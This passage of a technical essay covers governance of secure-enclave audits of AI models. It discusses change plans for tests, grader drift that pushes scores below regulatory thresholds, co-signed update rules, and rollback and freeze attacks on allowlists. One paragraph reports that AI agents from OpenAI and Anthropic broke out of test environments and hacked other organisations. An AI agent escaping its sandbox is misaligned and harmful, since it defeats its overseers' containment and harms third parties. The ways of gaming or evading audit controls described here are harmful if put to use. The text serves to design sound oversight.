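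Nobody settled whether the change was minor. The state called it minor, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit about the machines called it a substantial change without adequate testing. They asked for hand-marked paper ballots instead, and on 11 October the court denied one of their two motions and granted part of the other. The fix didn't touch the counting logic that the EAC's criteria protect, but voters can't vote for a candidate they can't see. The criteria mostly concern which part of the software changes, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. In an AI test, a change to a prompt's formatting might look equally trivial and still change the scores.

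The record was unclear too. The laboratory's one-page form, Pro V&V's *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form* (2020), says the laboratory reviewed the source code, watched the software being built, and tested it, but classifies the change as "De Minimis - No Testing Required". The form probably means that no further testing was necessary. An audit record should state which checks ran and what they found.

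The state also had no part in the approval. In the *State Defendants' Response to the Court's Order* (2020), its lawyers explained that the manufacturer decides whether to seek approval and makes the submission. An enclave can prevent anyone from installing a change before it is approved, because the runner can refuse any package that has not passed its check.

### A plan for model audits

An audit plan can use the FDA's approach, in which people approve the rule and a test decides each case. The developer, auditor and regulator agree on the plan. The code for the checks becomes part of the runner, which both sides have reviewed. The runner should also contain the limits, or the auditor could loosen them without anyone noticing.

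When a new package arrives, the runner compares its hashes with those of the last fully reviewed version to see which parts have changed. It does not rely on the auditor's description of the change. It then runs the check for each changed part and records the results in the attestation. The numbers in this example are illustrations:

| Change | Automatic check | Who is notified | Limit that sends it back to joint review |
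|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of an existing type | A public reference model scores within 3 points of its score on the reviewed questions | Regulator gets the questions; developer gets the new hash | More than a quarter of the questions are new |
| Correction to a grader | It agrees with human markers on 1,000 saved answers at least as often as the reviewed grader does | Regulator gets the code; developer gets the new hash | More than 20 of the 1,000 marks differ from the reviewed grader's |
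| Longer time limit | Nothing else has changed, and known correct solutions finish in time | Developer and regulator | More than 1.5 times the reviewed limit |
| Fix to the agent software | No new tools or network access; the reference model's score on practice tasks stays within 3 points | Regulator gets the code; developer gets the new hash | More than 200 lines differ from the reviewed version |
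| Developer's code for running the model | It calls only listed functions and gives the same answers to 99% of fixed prompts | Auditor and regulator | Fewer than 97% of answers match those of the reviewed version |
| Runner, form of the result, new tools or network access | None | All parties | Always |

The saved answers should come from public models, so that they contain none of the developer's secrets. The regulator should keep them secret from the auditor, who could otherwise write a grader that marks those 1,000 answers correctly but misgrades others. For a similar reason, the FDA asks companies in its guidance how they will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

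The plan should also limit retries. If a bad change has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, an auditor who submits ten variants of it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting one through. As with the number of runs, the developer's key service or an outside log has to count the attempts.

These checks are meant to catch honest mistakes, but a malicious grader could work correctly on every saved answer and misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. The developer still relies on the sandbox and the limit on what leaves the enclave to protect against that, so the plan should cover only changes whose worst possible leak the developer has already accepted.

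### Small changes that add up

A series of permitted changes can produce a system that nobody has reviewed, a problem called salami-slicing. According to the EAC's current list, it approved six changes to one voting system, ClearVote 2.5, between 30 December 2025 and 16 January 2026, and two more on 6 May. Each change may have been trivial, but none of the criteria in the 2019 notice concerns how far a system already differs from the version the EAC certified.

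The same thing could happen to a grader. Suppose the plan allows any correction that changes no more than 10 of the 1,000 marks, compared with the previous version. Each week the auditor submits a correction that turns 8 passes into fails. A model that scored 78 under the reviewed grader loses 0.8 points each time:

| Corrections since the last full review | Marks that differ from the previous version | Marks that differ from the reviewed version | Model's score |
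|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 77.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 70.0 |

Every correction passes. If a law requires safeguards for models that score 75 or more, the fourth correction exempts this model, although the model has not changed. Comparing each new version of the test with the last fully reviewed one would prevent this. With a limit of 20 marks, the third correction would go back to joint review while the model still scored above the threshold.

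The FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the latest version. The comparison with the latest version matters because a grader that has improved over several updates could suddenly get worse and still be better than the original. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a change plan, US law requires it to use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The company can use a modified version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

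The limit should apply to the number of marks that differ as well as the change in the average. If a correction turns 20 passes into fails and 20 fails into passes, the average stays the same but the grader now rewards different answers. The runner should also check the whole package together, since changes that are harmless separately can interact. For example, a longer time limit and a fix that lets an agent retry failed commands might each raise scores slightly but together raise them a lot.

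When a change exceeds the limit, reviewers read the complete difference between the current package and the reviewed one. This is often shorter than the separate changes combined, because ten edits to one function appear as a single edit. The version they approve becomes the new baseline. Rubber-stamping is especially harmful here because approval resets the measured drift to zero. To guard against this, the regulator can keep the first baseline and periodically compare the current test with it.

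A test can go stale even if its baseline is fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. Under an audit plan, permission to run a test could likewise end if the questions leak or several models score above 90%.

### What the plan does to the queue

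In the running example, 3 of the 10 weekly changes still needed review, and the average time to approval was 15 working days. If the plan covers two of those three, a grader correction and a fix to the agent software, only one change a week needs joint review. The load then falls to 0.3 and the average time to approval to about 2.1 working days.

Two things could make the wait longer. Some pre-approved changes will fail their checks and join the queue, and the change that still needs review is probably a difficult one:

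| Situation | Load | Mean time to approval (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan; 3 changes a week need review | 0.9 | 15 |
| Plan covers 2 of the 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| A quarter of the pre-approved changes fail their checks | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| The remaining change takes 3 days to review instead of 1.5 | 0.6 | 7.5 |

The parties also have to write and review the plan. If that took 15 days of the reviewers' time and the plan then saved two reviews a week, or 3 days, the reviewers would need five weeks to recover the time they spent. That is longer than the 20 working days the EU's code suggests for most evaluations, so the parties would need to agree the plan before the audit begins and reuse it for the developer's later models.

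## Who must sign an update, and what happens when someone refuses

A change plan helps only with changes that the parties foresaw and agreed to allow. Suppose models now pass nearly every task in a test of hacking ability. To make harder tasks possible, the auditor wants to give the agent a disassembler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable instructions. Under the example plan, a new tool always goes to joint review, and the developer's reviewers refuse it. They may have spotted a danger to the weights, or they may expect a harder test to delay a release. Either way, the audit needs a rule for what happens after a refusal.

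Under a co-signed update policy, each party has a private signing key, and the enclave or the key service accepts a new version only with the signatures the policy requires. The policy states who must sign each kind of change, what the signatures cover, and who may change the policy.

### What the parties sign

A key service needs only a signed hash, but a regulator who later wants to know what the parties agreed to needs more. A signed approval should cover:

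- the source code, so that the signature refers to something a person can read;
- the build recipe, meaning the compiler, libraries and settings;
- the resulting hash;
- the purpose, such as "trial run with a public model", so that nobody can reuse the approval to run the code on secret weights;
- an expiry date, because anyone who keeps a copy of a signature can present it again years later.

The parties cannot all sign for the same things, because the developer must not see the test questions and so cannot vouch for them. It can sign for what it can check, such as the tools, the network access and the form of the result, and sign only a hash of the questions.

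*It Takes Two to #MeToo* (Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia, 2018) describes a system that stores reports of sexual harassment and passes them to the authorities only when a second person reports the same perpetrator. Its enclaves do nothing without "leases", or signed permissions, from at least k of the n administrators. A lease names one enclave and its role, either accepting reports or searching for matches, and expires after, for example, a day. The enclave takes the time from a trusted clock on the chip, since the machine's owner could otherwise turn the clock back and keep using an old lease. Before renewing a lease, the administrators' software checks the enclave's signed log for errors and missing hourly entries.

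Permission to run a test in an audit could expire unless the parties renewed it, and software could handle the renewal as long as nothing had changed.

### A written constitution

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's open-source software for services that several organisations run together in enclaves. The members of a service write their decision rule as a program, called the constitution. According to Microsoft's *Governance*, this program typically lists the actions members may propose, checks that each proposal is well formed, determines from the votes whether it passes, and carries it out if it does.

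Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* describes how voting works in CCF. Any member can submit a signed proposal, and each can vote on it once. Each vote, called a ballot, is a small program that reads the proposal and the current state of the service and returns yes or no. Whenever a ballot arrives, CCF reruns all the ballots and passes the results to the constitution. The proposer can withdraw a proposal until it passes, but it stays visible. CCF records every proposal and vote in a ledger in plain text, so an auditor should propose the hash of a grader rather than the grader itself.

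In Microsoft's worked example, a service with three members votes on whether to admit a fourth. Member 1 proposes the change and votes yes, member 2 votes no, and member 3 votes yes. A majority is enough, so the new member joins at once. By the same rule, if the auditor proposed the disassembler and only the developer voted no, it would go into the test.

Ballots can also contain conditions. One sample ballot counts as a yes only if the proposal extends a certificate and the new period is at most 365 days. An audit ballot could similarly approve any time limit up to 1.5 times the reviewed one, which would put part of the change plan into the vote. CCF runs ballots more than once, so a yes can later become a no. For example, a developer could approve a new grader only for as long as the grader it was compared with remains in use. Another sample ballot is a yes to any proposal. It looks like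 rubber-stamping in the ledger, but Microsoft points out that members may have studied the proposal elsewhere before casting it.

Microsoft provides sample constitutions with different voting rules. One requires a strict majority, such as three votes out of four or two out of three. Another requires the same majority but lets any member veto a proposal. A third also lets an operator install new code alone, which matters mostly for urgent security repairs.

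A majority with a veto is weaker than a rule that everyone must sign. If a proposal passes as soon as it has a majority, two of three parties could approve an update while the third is still reading it, and a later veto would have no effect. A waiting period before the update takes effect would leave time to object.

Members can change the constitution under its existing rules. Under a strict-majority rule, the auditor and the regulator could vote to take away the developer's vote or admit new members who agree with them. If amendments needed only an ordinary vote, any party that could win one could avoid a stricter rule by amending it first, so amendments should need at least as many signatures as the most sensitive change in the policy.

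### What each party can do alone

The developer can refuse an update, whatever the policy says, if its own key service holds the key to the weights. A vote binds the developer only if it has handed the key to a service that the parties govern together, such as one built on CCF. The auditor can withhold its questions in the same way. Developers have little reason to give up this control unless a law or contract requires it, or the shared service limits what the other parties can do with the key.

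If the keys are in a shared service, the signing rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who can block an update | Who can push one through |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and auditor both sign | Either of them | Only both together |
| Regulator signs alone | The regulator | The regulator |
| Any two of the three sign | Any two | Any two |
| Majority with a veto | Anyone who objects in time | Any two, if the third is slow |
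| Silence counts as consent after a deadline | Anyone who objects in time | Anyone, if the others stay silent |

If the developer and auditor must both sign, the developer can keep an old test in force by refusing. It can also stall without openly refusing, since three rounds of questions that each take a week would use up most of a 20-day audit. Or it can bargain, for example by offering to accept the disassembler if the auditor drops its hardest task. The auditor has the same power over corrections the developer wants, such as a repair to a grader that marks right answers wrong.

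The effect of refusing to sign an update depends on whether the old approval stays valid. If it does, the developer can keep using the old, easier test. If all approvals lapse after 90 days, a refusal eventually leaves no test at all. That hurts a developer who needs a current result to release a model, but it suits one who doesn't. An expiry date therefore strengthens the auditor's position only where a law or a customer requires the audit.

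A policy can also restrict the grounds for refusing. It could require the developer to explain in writing how a change endangers its secrets, and have an outside expert judge the claim. This would have settled the disassembler case, but disputed changes would have to wait for another reviewer.

If the regulator signs alone, nobody can stall the test, but the regulator can run any code on the weights, including code that copies them. The danger is much smaller if the regulator can sign only evaluation packages, because the runner still limits what leaves the enclave. The developer would still have no chance to point out an unfair question, and a thief would need only one key to sign a package.

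Requiring two signatures out of three prevents any one party from blocking a change, but lets two combine against the third. The auditor and the regulator could send the weights into an enclave that the developer considers unsafe. The developer and an auditor it pays could agree on an easier test over the regulator's objection. A government that wants a domestic company to release its model quickly could side with the developer against the auditor. A developer that appoints the third party may in effect have two votes.

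These signing rules also differ in their risks of theft and delay. Suppose each party has a 2% chance per year of losing its key to the same thief, and a 10% chance of failing to sign a good update in time. If k of n parties must sign, the thief needs k keys, and an update stalls when more than n − k parties fail to sign. For two of three, the chance that the thief gets enough keys in a year is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, and the chance that an update stalls is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

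| Signatures needed | Thief can sign a bad update, per year | Good update stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

The percentages are illustrative and assume that the parties' failures to sign are independent. But a developer that dislikes harder tests will refuse all of them, so every such update stalls under a two-of-two rule. Under a two-of-three rule, the update needs both other parties, who sign in time in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. This large improvement is the main argument for bringing in a third party.

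Presumed consent deals with stalling more directly. The developer has, say, five working days to object, after which the update counts as approved. But reviewers may also be silent because they are overloaded. If a team can review only a third of the changes it receives, as in the earlier example, the rest would take effect unread. An auditor who wanted to hide a bad change could submit it with many harmless ones, and reviewers who picked changes at random would miss it two times in three. Treating silence as consent is therefore tolerable for changes that the sandbox confines, but silence on changes to the runner should count as refusal.

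### Why an upgrade rule reopens the enclave

The harassment-report service encrypts reports with a key that exists only inside its enclaves, and an enclave passes that key only to another enclave with the same image hash. Even if every administrator conspired, they could not read an unmatched report without breaking the hardware. But a repaired version of the program would have a different hash, so it could not get the key either.

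Harnik and colleagues therefore propose an override in the original code, which would release the key to a different program if enough administrators and others signed special leases. They acknowledge that this undermines the system's security premise. Anyone who can approve new code can approve code that prints the key, so the secrecy of the reports would depend on the signers as well as the hardware. They want such upgrades to be very rare and to need consent from outside the usual group, for example from senior managers, and they want the criteria written into the enclave's code.

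Hard-coding the criteria stops an administrator from quietly loosening them in a settings file, but an approved upgrade can still weaken or remove them. Microsoft similarly warns that in CCF, an operator who is allowed to update the code can install a version that ignores the constitution's limits. In practice, the rule for approving code updates therefore governs changes to everything the code protects.

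A rule for very rare upgrades would suit the runner but not a test that changes ten times a week. The owners of the secrets differ as well. The administrators of the harassment service vote on other people's reports, whereas in an audit the party they might outvote owns the weights. A developer would be foolish to put its key into a shared service if two others could replace the runner without it. It has less to fear if they can only replace packages. One possible division is:

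| What changes | Who must sign | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and graders within the change plan | Auditor, after the automatic checks | It has no vote |
| Other changes that stay inside the sandbox | Any two of the three | Auditor and regulator can go ahead |
| Runner, form of the result or network access | All three | The old version stays until its approval expires |
| The change plan or the signing rule | All three | The old rule stays |

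The disassembler runs inside the sandbox and needs no network, so the auditor and regulator could approve it over the developer's objection. A developer who believed the tool could break out of the sandbox would have to persuade one of them to reject it. That is a drawback for developers, and some would probably refuse to join on these terms.

If the developer and auditor sign each computation separately, they don't need a standing rule for upgrades. They sign a plan that lists the inputs, steps and outputs, and the enclave runs only what they signed. Each step is either code or a prompt to a named AI model whose weights both sides can examine. A new version of the test needs a new plan, so no signature extends to later code, but either side can veto any correction, however small. Prompts are also hard to agree on, because two similar wordings may produce different results on data that one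 side has never seen.

Signed plans work best for a question that stays the same each time it is asked, such as a weekly check on whether a developer trained on a certain kind of data. Each check returns a single yes or no, so little can leak. A developer that fears a false accusation might refuse to sign, but the plan can include an appeal. The developer would then submit further evidence to the same enclave, under prompts that both sides have signed. A log of rejected appeals would reveal a developer that keeps rewording its evidence until something passes.

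A signed plan shows only that the agreed computation ran. The developer could do the forbidden training on other machines, whose records never reach the enclave. The auditor therefore has to return periodically, with access to the developer's systems, to check that the plan still receives the real data and to look for new questions. Those visits are a natural time to agree on new plans. But if plans changed only at quarterly visits, a faulty grader could keep running for up to three months.

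### What the law says when the parties disagree

In the European Union, a developer's refusal is no longer final, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, either because the information it already has is insufficient or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request has to state its purpose, a time limit and the fines for failing to comply. The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the company first.

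The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission set the technical means and conditions of access, which may extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the company's own employees can access. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A co-signing rule that let a developer block every new version of a test would probably be such a constraint, though no court has ruled on this.

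The articles on evaluations do not specify who approves a change to a test. A company may object to the appointed experts, for example over their independence, but it has no equivalent right to comment on the questions. The Commission's decision must specify the access but not the test, so the Commission could probably revise its questions every week without a new decision. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. A shared ledger like CCF's might conflict with such an order if it notified the developer of each change to the test. Of the possible signing rules, European law comes closest to having the regulator sign alone, with use of the hardware as an optional courtesy to the developer.

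A fine comes too late to help an audit in progress, because the company has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, three quarters of the four weeks that the EU's code suggests for an evaluation. The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

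By 6 December 2026, the Commission had used its powers only to send requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is preparing formal investigations of both companies, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether this covers incidents during internal testing. If the exemption is broad, it could also limit the Commission's access to models before release, when a developer's refusal to sign matters most.

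The United States has no comparable law, but there are three serious bills in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the licence that each advanced model would need |
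| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give the regulator control of the tests as well as the decision, making it the closest of the three to the European approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties, emergency powers and due process for the companies. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

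Neither this announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions who would approve a revised test. That is more likely to be settled in the detailed rules. A July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write several sets of rules, including those for licensing and overseeing the verification organisations. A licence could require these organisations to keep their tests current, and could state when a developer may object.

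Auditors and developers may set the rules for signing updates in their contracts before Congress sets any. The White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Each contract could then have its own update rule, negotiated between an auditor that wants the work and the company that pays for it.

### Who decides what the test looks for

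Whoever can update a test decides what it looks for. By changing one sentence in a grader's prompt, someone could make it search a model's answers for criticism of the government instead of weapons instructions. The enclave would attest to either version. Limits on the output wouldn't prevent this, because both versions return a pass or a fail, and nobody outside the audit can read a secret test.

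The US government already influences model releases without a law that sets the grounds for doing so. In 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking the order. The government's worries about cyberattacks may have been justified, and neither case depended on a test in an enclave. But a regulator that alone controlled a secret test could make similar decisions and justify them with a score that nobody else could check.

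Giving the developer control would be worse for the audit's purpose, since the developer could remove any test its model fails. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of confirming an approach the company has already chosen. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. For an enclave audit, this suggests that the developer should have to sign any change that could expose its secrets, and should have a right to comment on the rest.

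That leaves the auditor with a good deal of power. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could read a sample of past versions and compare each with the purpose in the signed approval, rather than sign every update and lengthen the queue. This works only if the purpose is specific, such as testing whether a model helps with making nerve agents, because almost any question fits a purpose such as "safety".

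Auditors could also publish a test's questions once the test is stale and secrecy matters less. The signed hashes would prove that the auditors had used these questions. Some questions, such as those about weapons, would have to stay secret even then, and the overseer would be the only outsider able to read them.

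## Lists of approved image hashes and their versions

Once the parties have signed a version of the runner, they add its image hash to an allowlist. Each time an enclave requests the model's weights or the questions, a key service releases them only if the enclave's image hash is on the list. The simplest allowlist contains only hashes, which becomes a problem when the parties fix a flaw in the runner. Suppose a flaw in runner 11 lets an evaluation package read the weights. The parties approve runner 12, which fixes the flaw, and add its hash. Runner 11 is still on the list, so anyone who can start an enclave can start the old runner and use the flaw to get the weights.

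### What an entry holds

An allowlist can prevent this if each entry holds more than a hash. An entry for runner 12 might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Image hash | The fingerprint of runner 12 |
| Source | The exact source code and build recipe |
| Version number | 12 |
| Security version | 4 |
| May be used with | The developer's unreleased models; text-only tests |
| First and last valid date | 7 December 2026 to 3 January 2027 |
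| Signatures | Developer, auditor, regulator |
| Withdrawal | None; otherwise the date, the reason and the signatures |

The security version goes up only when a release repairs a security flaw, so several releases can share the same version. Withdrawing an entry requires a separate signed notice, because editing a signed entry would invalidate its signatures. Each key service can check the permitted uses for the secret it holds, since the developer's service receives the enclave's request for a specific model and the auditor's service receives its request for specific questions.

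*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a common format for such entries, with an identifier, a signer and an optional validity period. It describes the validity period as the time during which the signer promises to maintain information about the entry's status. After that period, the software may be as sound as before, but nobody has promised to withdraw the entry if someone finds a flaw.

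### The rule for releasing a key

With such entries, a key service can decide without a person's help. It checks that the attestation is genuine, then releases the key only if:

- the image hash is on the list, and no withdrawal notice applies to it;
- today's date falls within the valid dates;
- the security version is at or above the current minimum;
- everyone whose signature the policy requires has signed the entry, and the signatures verify;
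- the entry covers this model or this test.

If the minimum security version is now 4 and runner 11 has version 3, the service refuses runner 11 even though its hash, dates and signatures are valid. The service has to take the security version from the signed entry or the hardware's report, because a flawed runner could report any version number.

dstack's key service applies a shorter rule. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, each application has a contract, a small program on a blockchain, which stores the approved hashes and the approved machines. When an enclave asks for its keys, the service verifies the attestation and then reads the contract to see whether both the hash and the machine are there. Only the contract's owner, which can be one person or a group that signs together, can add to either list. Someone who broke into Phala's own servers could not add a hash, because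 those servers can read the contract but cannot write to it. The blockchain also keeps every signature permanently, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so a regulator could see who approved which version and when.

The hash covers dstack's whole description of the application, including its start-up script and whether its logs are public, so changing any of these requires a new entry. The description lists the names of the environment variables that the application may read but not their values, so the hash doesn't cover the values. Phala states that nobody can run a new container image under an approved hash, but zkSecurity's review showed that this is true only if the description identifies each container image by its own hash.

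The check has no dates and no minimum version. A hash stays on the list until the owner removes it.

### Starting an old version again

The trick with runner 11 is a rollback attack, a term used by The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for securing software updates. According to TUF's *Security*, the attacker supplies software older than the user has already seen and later exploits its flaws. Signatures don't prevent this, because the old version's signatures are genuine.

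Lit Protocol, which runs its service on dstack, has a careful approval process that still leaves this problem open. For each new release, two of four signers must add its hash to the list, and then an automated build system must install it. An enclave running an unlisted version starts but gets no keys, and listing a version has no effect until it is installed.

Going back to an earlier release needs only the second action, because old hashes stay on the list. This helps when a new release breaks something, but it also lets an attacker who controls installation bring back any old version that the signers have not removed. Removing a version takes another two signatures out of four, and in an audit somebody would have to remember to remove the old versions after every security repair.

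By setting a minimum security version, the parties can bar all the flawed versions at once. Personal computers adopted this method for Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. Computers used to store the hashes of banned programs, but the storage was small, and one flaw in a widely used program meant banning many different binaries, according to the blogger mjg59. Now each component carries a generation number, which its makers raise when they fix an exploitable flaw, and the computer stores only the lowest number it will accept for each product. This takes little storage, according to the documentation of iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network.

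Because the security version is separate from the release number, a repair doesn't force everyone onto the newest release. If an auditor is halfway through an audit on runner 9, the runner's maintainers can issue runner 9.1 with the repair and security version 4, and nothing else about the test has to change. A minimum security version can't bar runner 14 while allowing the older runner 13 if both have the same security version, so the parties still need to withdraw individual releases when a newer one introduces a fault.

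Commercial key services already support this kind of check. In one of Microsoft's example policies for Intel enclaves, the service releases a key only if the image hash matches, the right party signed the enclave and the security version is greater than 1. The version requirement adds little to a policy with one hash but would matter in a policy with thirty.

The service also has to remember the minimum version number. AVID (2026), a database of vulnerabilities relevant to AI, describes a fault in go-tuf, an implementation of TUF. The program compared the version numbers of newly downloaded files with zero instead of with the last number it had accepted, so every old file passed the check.

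Even a stored minimum fails if whoever runs the machine can restore last month's copy of the disk. PALÆMON, a service that holds secrets for other enclaves, prevents this with a hardware counter that can only go up. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, describe the steps:

1. At start-up, PALÆMON compares the counter with a number in its encrypted database and stops if they differ.
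2. It raises the counter by one, which leaves the database one behind.
3. When it shuts down normally, it raises the database's number to match.

PALÆMON will not start from an old copy of the database, because the copy's number is too low. It also will not restart after a crash, because a crash leaves the database's number one too low. Gregor and colleagues accept this and expect operators to switch to another instance.

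Someone also has to choose the minimum version sensibly. Microsoft's CCF keeps a minimum firmware version for each processor model. According to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, the first machine in a new network sets the minimum to its own version. If its firmware is old, the minimum is too low from the start.

Setting the minimum version too high stops the audit. Someone who stole a signing key could raise it to a million, and no runner would qualify. TUF's designers call a similar attack a fast-forward attack. They recover by replacing the stolen keys and deleting the stored files, so that legitimate version numbers are accepted again. Raising the minimum should therefore require more than one signature, although urgent withdrawals may need a faster process.

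### How long an approval should last

If nobody removes old entries, the list keeps growing. Giving each entry an expiry date limits the list's length without relying on anyone to remember to remove it. The number of versions that can run at any time is the number released per week multiplied by the number of weeks each stays valid. The last column below assumes that a flawed runner came out last week, this week's release fixes it, and nobody raises the minimum version or withdraws the flawed one.

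| Weeks an approval lasts | Live versions, with weekly releases | Weeks the flawed runner can still start |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 26 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shorter approvals require more frequent signing. A runner that doesn't change for a year needs 13 renewals if each approval lasts four weeks, and two if each lasts 26. With the earlier illustrative figures, a renewal that needs both the developer and the auditor is late 19% of the time. The chance of at least one late renewal in a year is then 1 − 0.81¹³, or 94%, for four-week approvals, and 34% for 26-week ones. Each late renewal could halt an audit. People who re-sign the same hash every month are also likely to stop checking it.

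An authority in a separate enclave issues short-lived certificates to approved versions of PALÆMON itself, so that operators have to upgrade. The approved hashes are part of the authority's code, so nobody can quietly edit them. But every new version of PALÆMON first requires a new version of the authority, which a board of stakeholders has to approve.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes frequent re-signing, or "heartbeats", as by far the most controversial part of the design, because it guards against a fairly narrow threat. That threat is more plausible in an audit than in ordinary software, since one party may benefit from keeping an old version in use.

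### Lists that arrive late or disagree

A withdrawal takes effect only if the key service receives the updated list. Someone between the service and the list can prevent this by continuing to send yesterday's list, which TUF's designers call a freeze attack. The signatures verify and the version number is no lower than before, so the rollback check passes, and the service continues to treat runner 11 as approved after the parties have withdrawn it.

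The Update Framework counters this by splitting the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Equivalent in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that the other roles may use | Who may approve what |
| Targets | The hashes of approved files | The entries for runners and packages |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all the target lists | Which runner list and package list belong together |
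| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest snapshot, re-signed often | A daily statement of which list is current |

Software renews the timestamp automatically, so its key has to be online, where it is easier to steal. A thief could not use the key to approve any code. At worst, they could keep a service on an old list until the other signatures expired.

This division removes much of the conflict over how long approvals should last. People can sign entries for 26 weeks while software re-signs the current list every day. A withdrawal then takes effect within a day, because a service that cannot get a fresh timestamp stops releasing keys. But if the timestamp server fails, every audit stops within a day.

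TUF also records the time once, at the start of an update, and checks expiry dates against it so that a file cannot expire halfway through. An audit could do the same by checking dates only when the enclave requests a key. Otherwise a run that started at 11 pm might fail because the list expired at midnight.

The developer and the auditor can also hold different lists. Suppose the auditor has been told that runner 11 is withdrawn and the developer has not. If an operator starts runner 11, the auditor's service withholds the questions and the audit fails, but the developer's service still releases the weights, which runner 11 can leak. The party with the older list bears the risk, so each has a reason to want a single public list that both services read.

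The two services should also switch versions together. The draft standard supports this with a signed list that activates a set of entries as a whole. Birkholz and colleagues require the verifier to reject the entire list if any entry is unavailable. A new runner and the packages written for it would then become valid at the same moment or not at all.

A public list contains only hashes and dates, but someone can sometimes work out a short file's contents from its hash. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible answer keys for 20 questions with four options each, and someone who knows the file's format could hash them all in minutes on a graphics chip. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

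A blockchain gives all its readers the same list, but the key service still has to fetch the latest state of the chain. If it relies on one server, whoever runs that server can keep supplying an old list. The developer also runs its own key service, so it could ignore the withdrawal of an approved image if it preferred the old version. The regulator can catch this if each result includes the version of the list that was in force, and it rejects results with an old one.

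### Tracing a hash to its source

An image hash in the list is useless to a reviewer who cannot connect it to source code. Wilde and colleagues found few reproducible deployments, so many real lists probably contain such hashes.

Lit Protocol warns that its signers would defeat the whole arrangement if they approved these 32 bytes blindly. It asks them to confirm three things:

- The image came from reviewed code in the public repository. A signature from the automated build service, recorded in a public log, shows this.
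- The signer can recompute the hash from the application's configuration file.
- Somebody has reviewed the difference between the old release and the new one.

The second check shows that the hash belongs to the configuration file, which identifies each container by its hash, but it does not show that the containers were built from the published source. The signer relies on the build service for that, which would be unnecessary with a reproducible build.

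Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative for software that is hard to build reproducibly. An enclave running the reviewed dstack operating system fetches an exact snapshot of the source, compiles it, and attests to the result. This suits secret graders particularly well. The regulator could read a grader's source and compute its hash. The enclave could then attest that the source with that hash compiled to a program with a given hash, without showing the code to the developer. However, anyone who later checks the attestation has to trust the compiler in the build enclave as well as the hardware.

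### When versions multiply

Suppose four runners, six evaluation packages and three versions of the graphics driver are in use, making 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations. If the parties approve each combination, a seventh package adds 12 more entries to the list. If they approve the parts separately, they need 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 entries, and the seventh package adds one. But separate approval permits every combination, including any in which an old driver and a new runner do not work safely together.

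Keeping the packages out of the developer's decision, as the design with a stable runner does, helps because the developer then has to consider only the 12 pairs of runner and driver.

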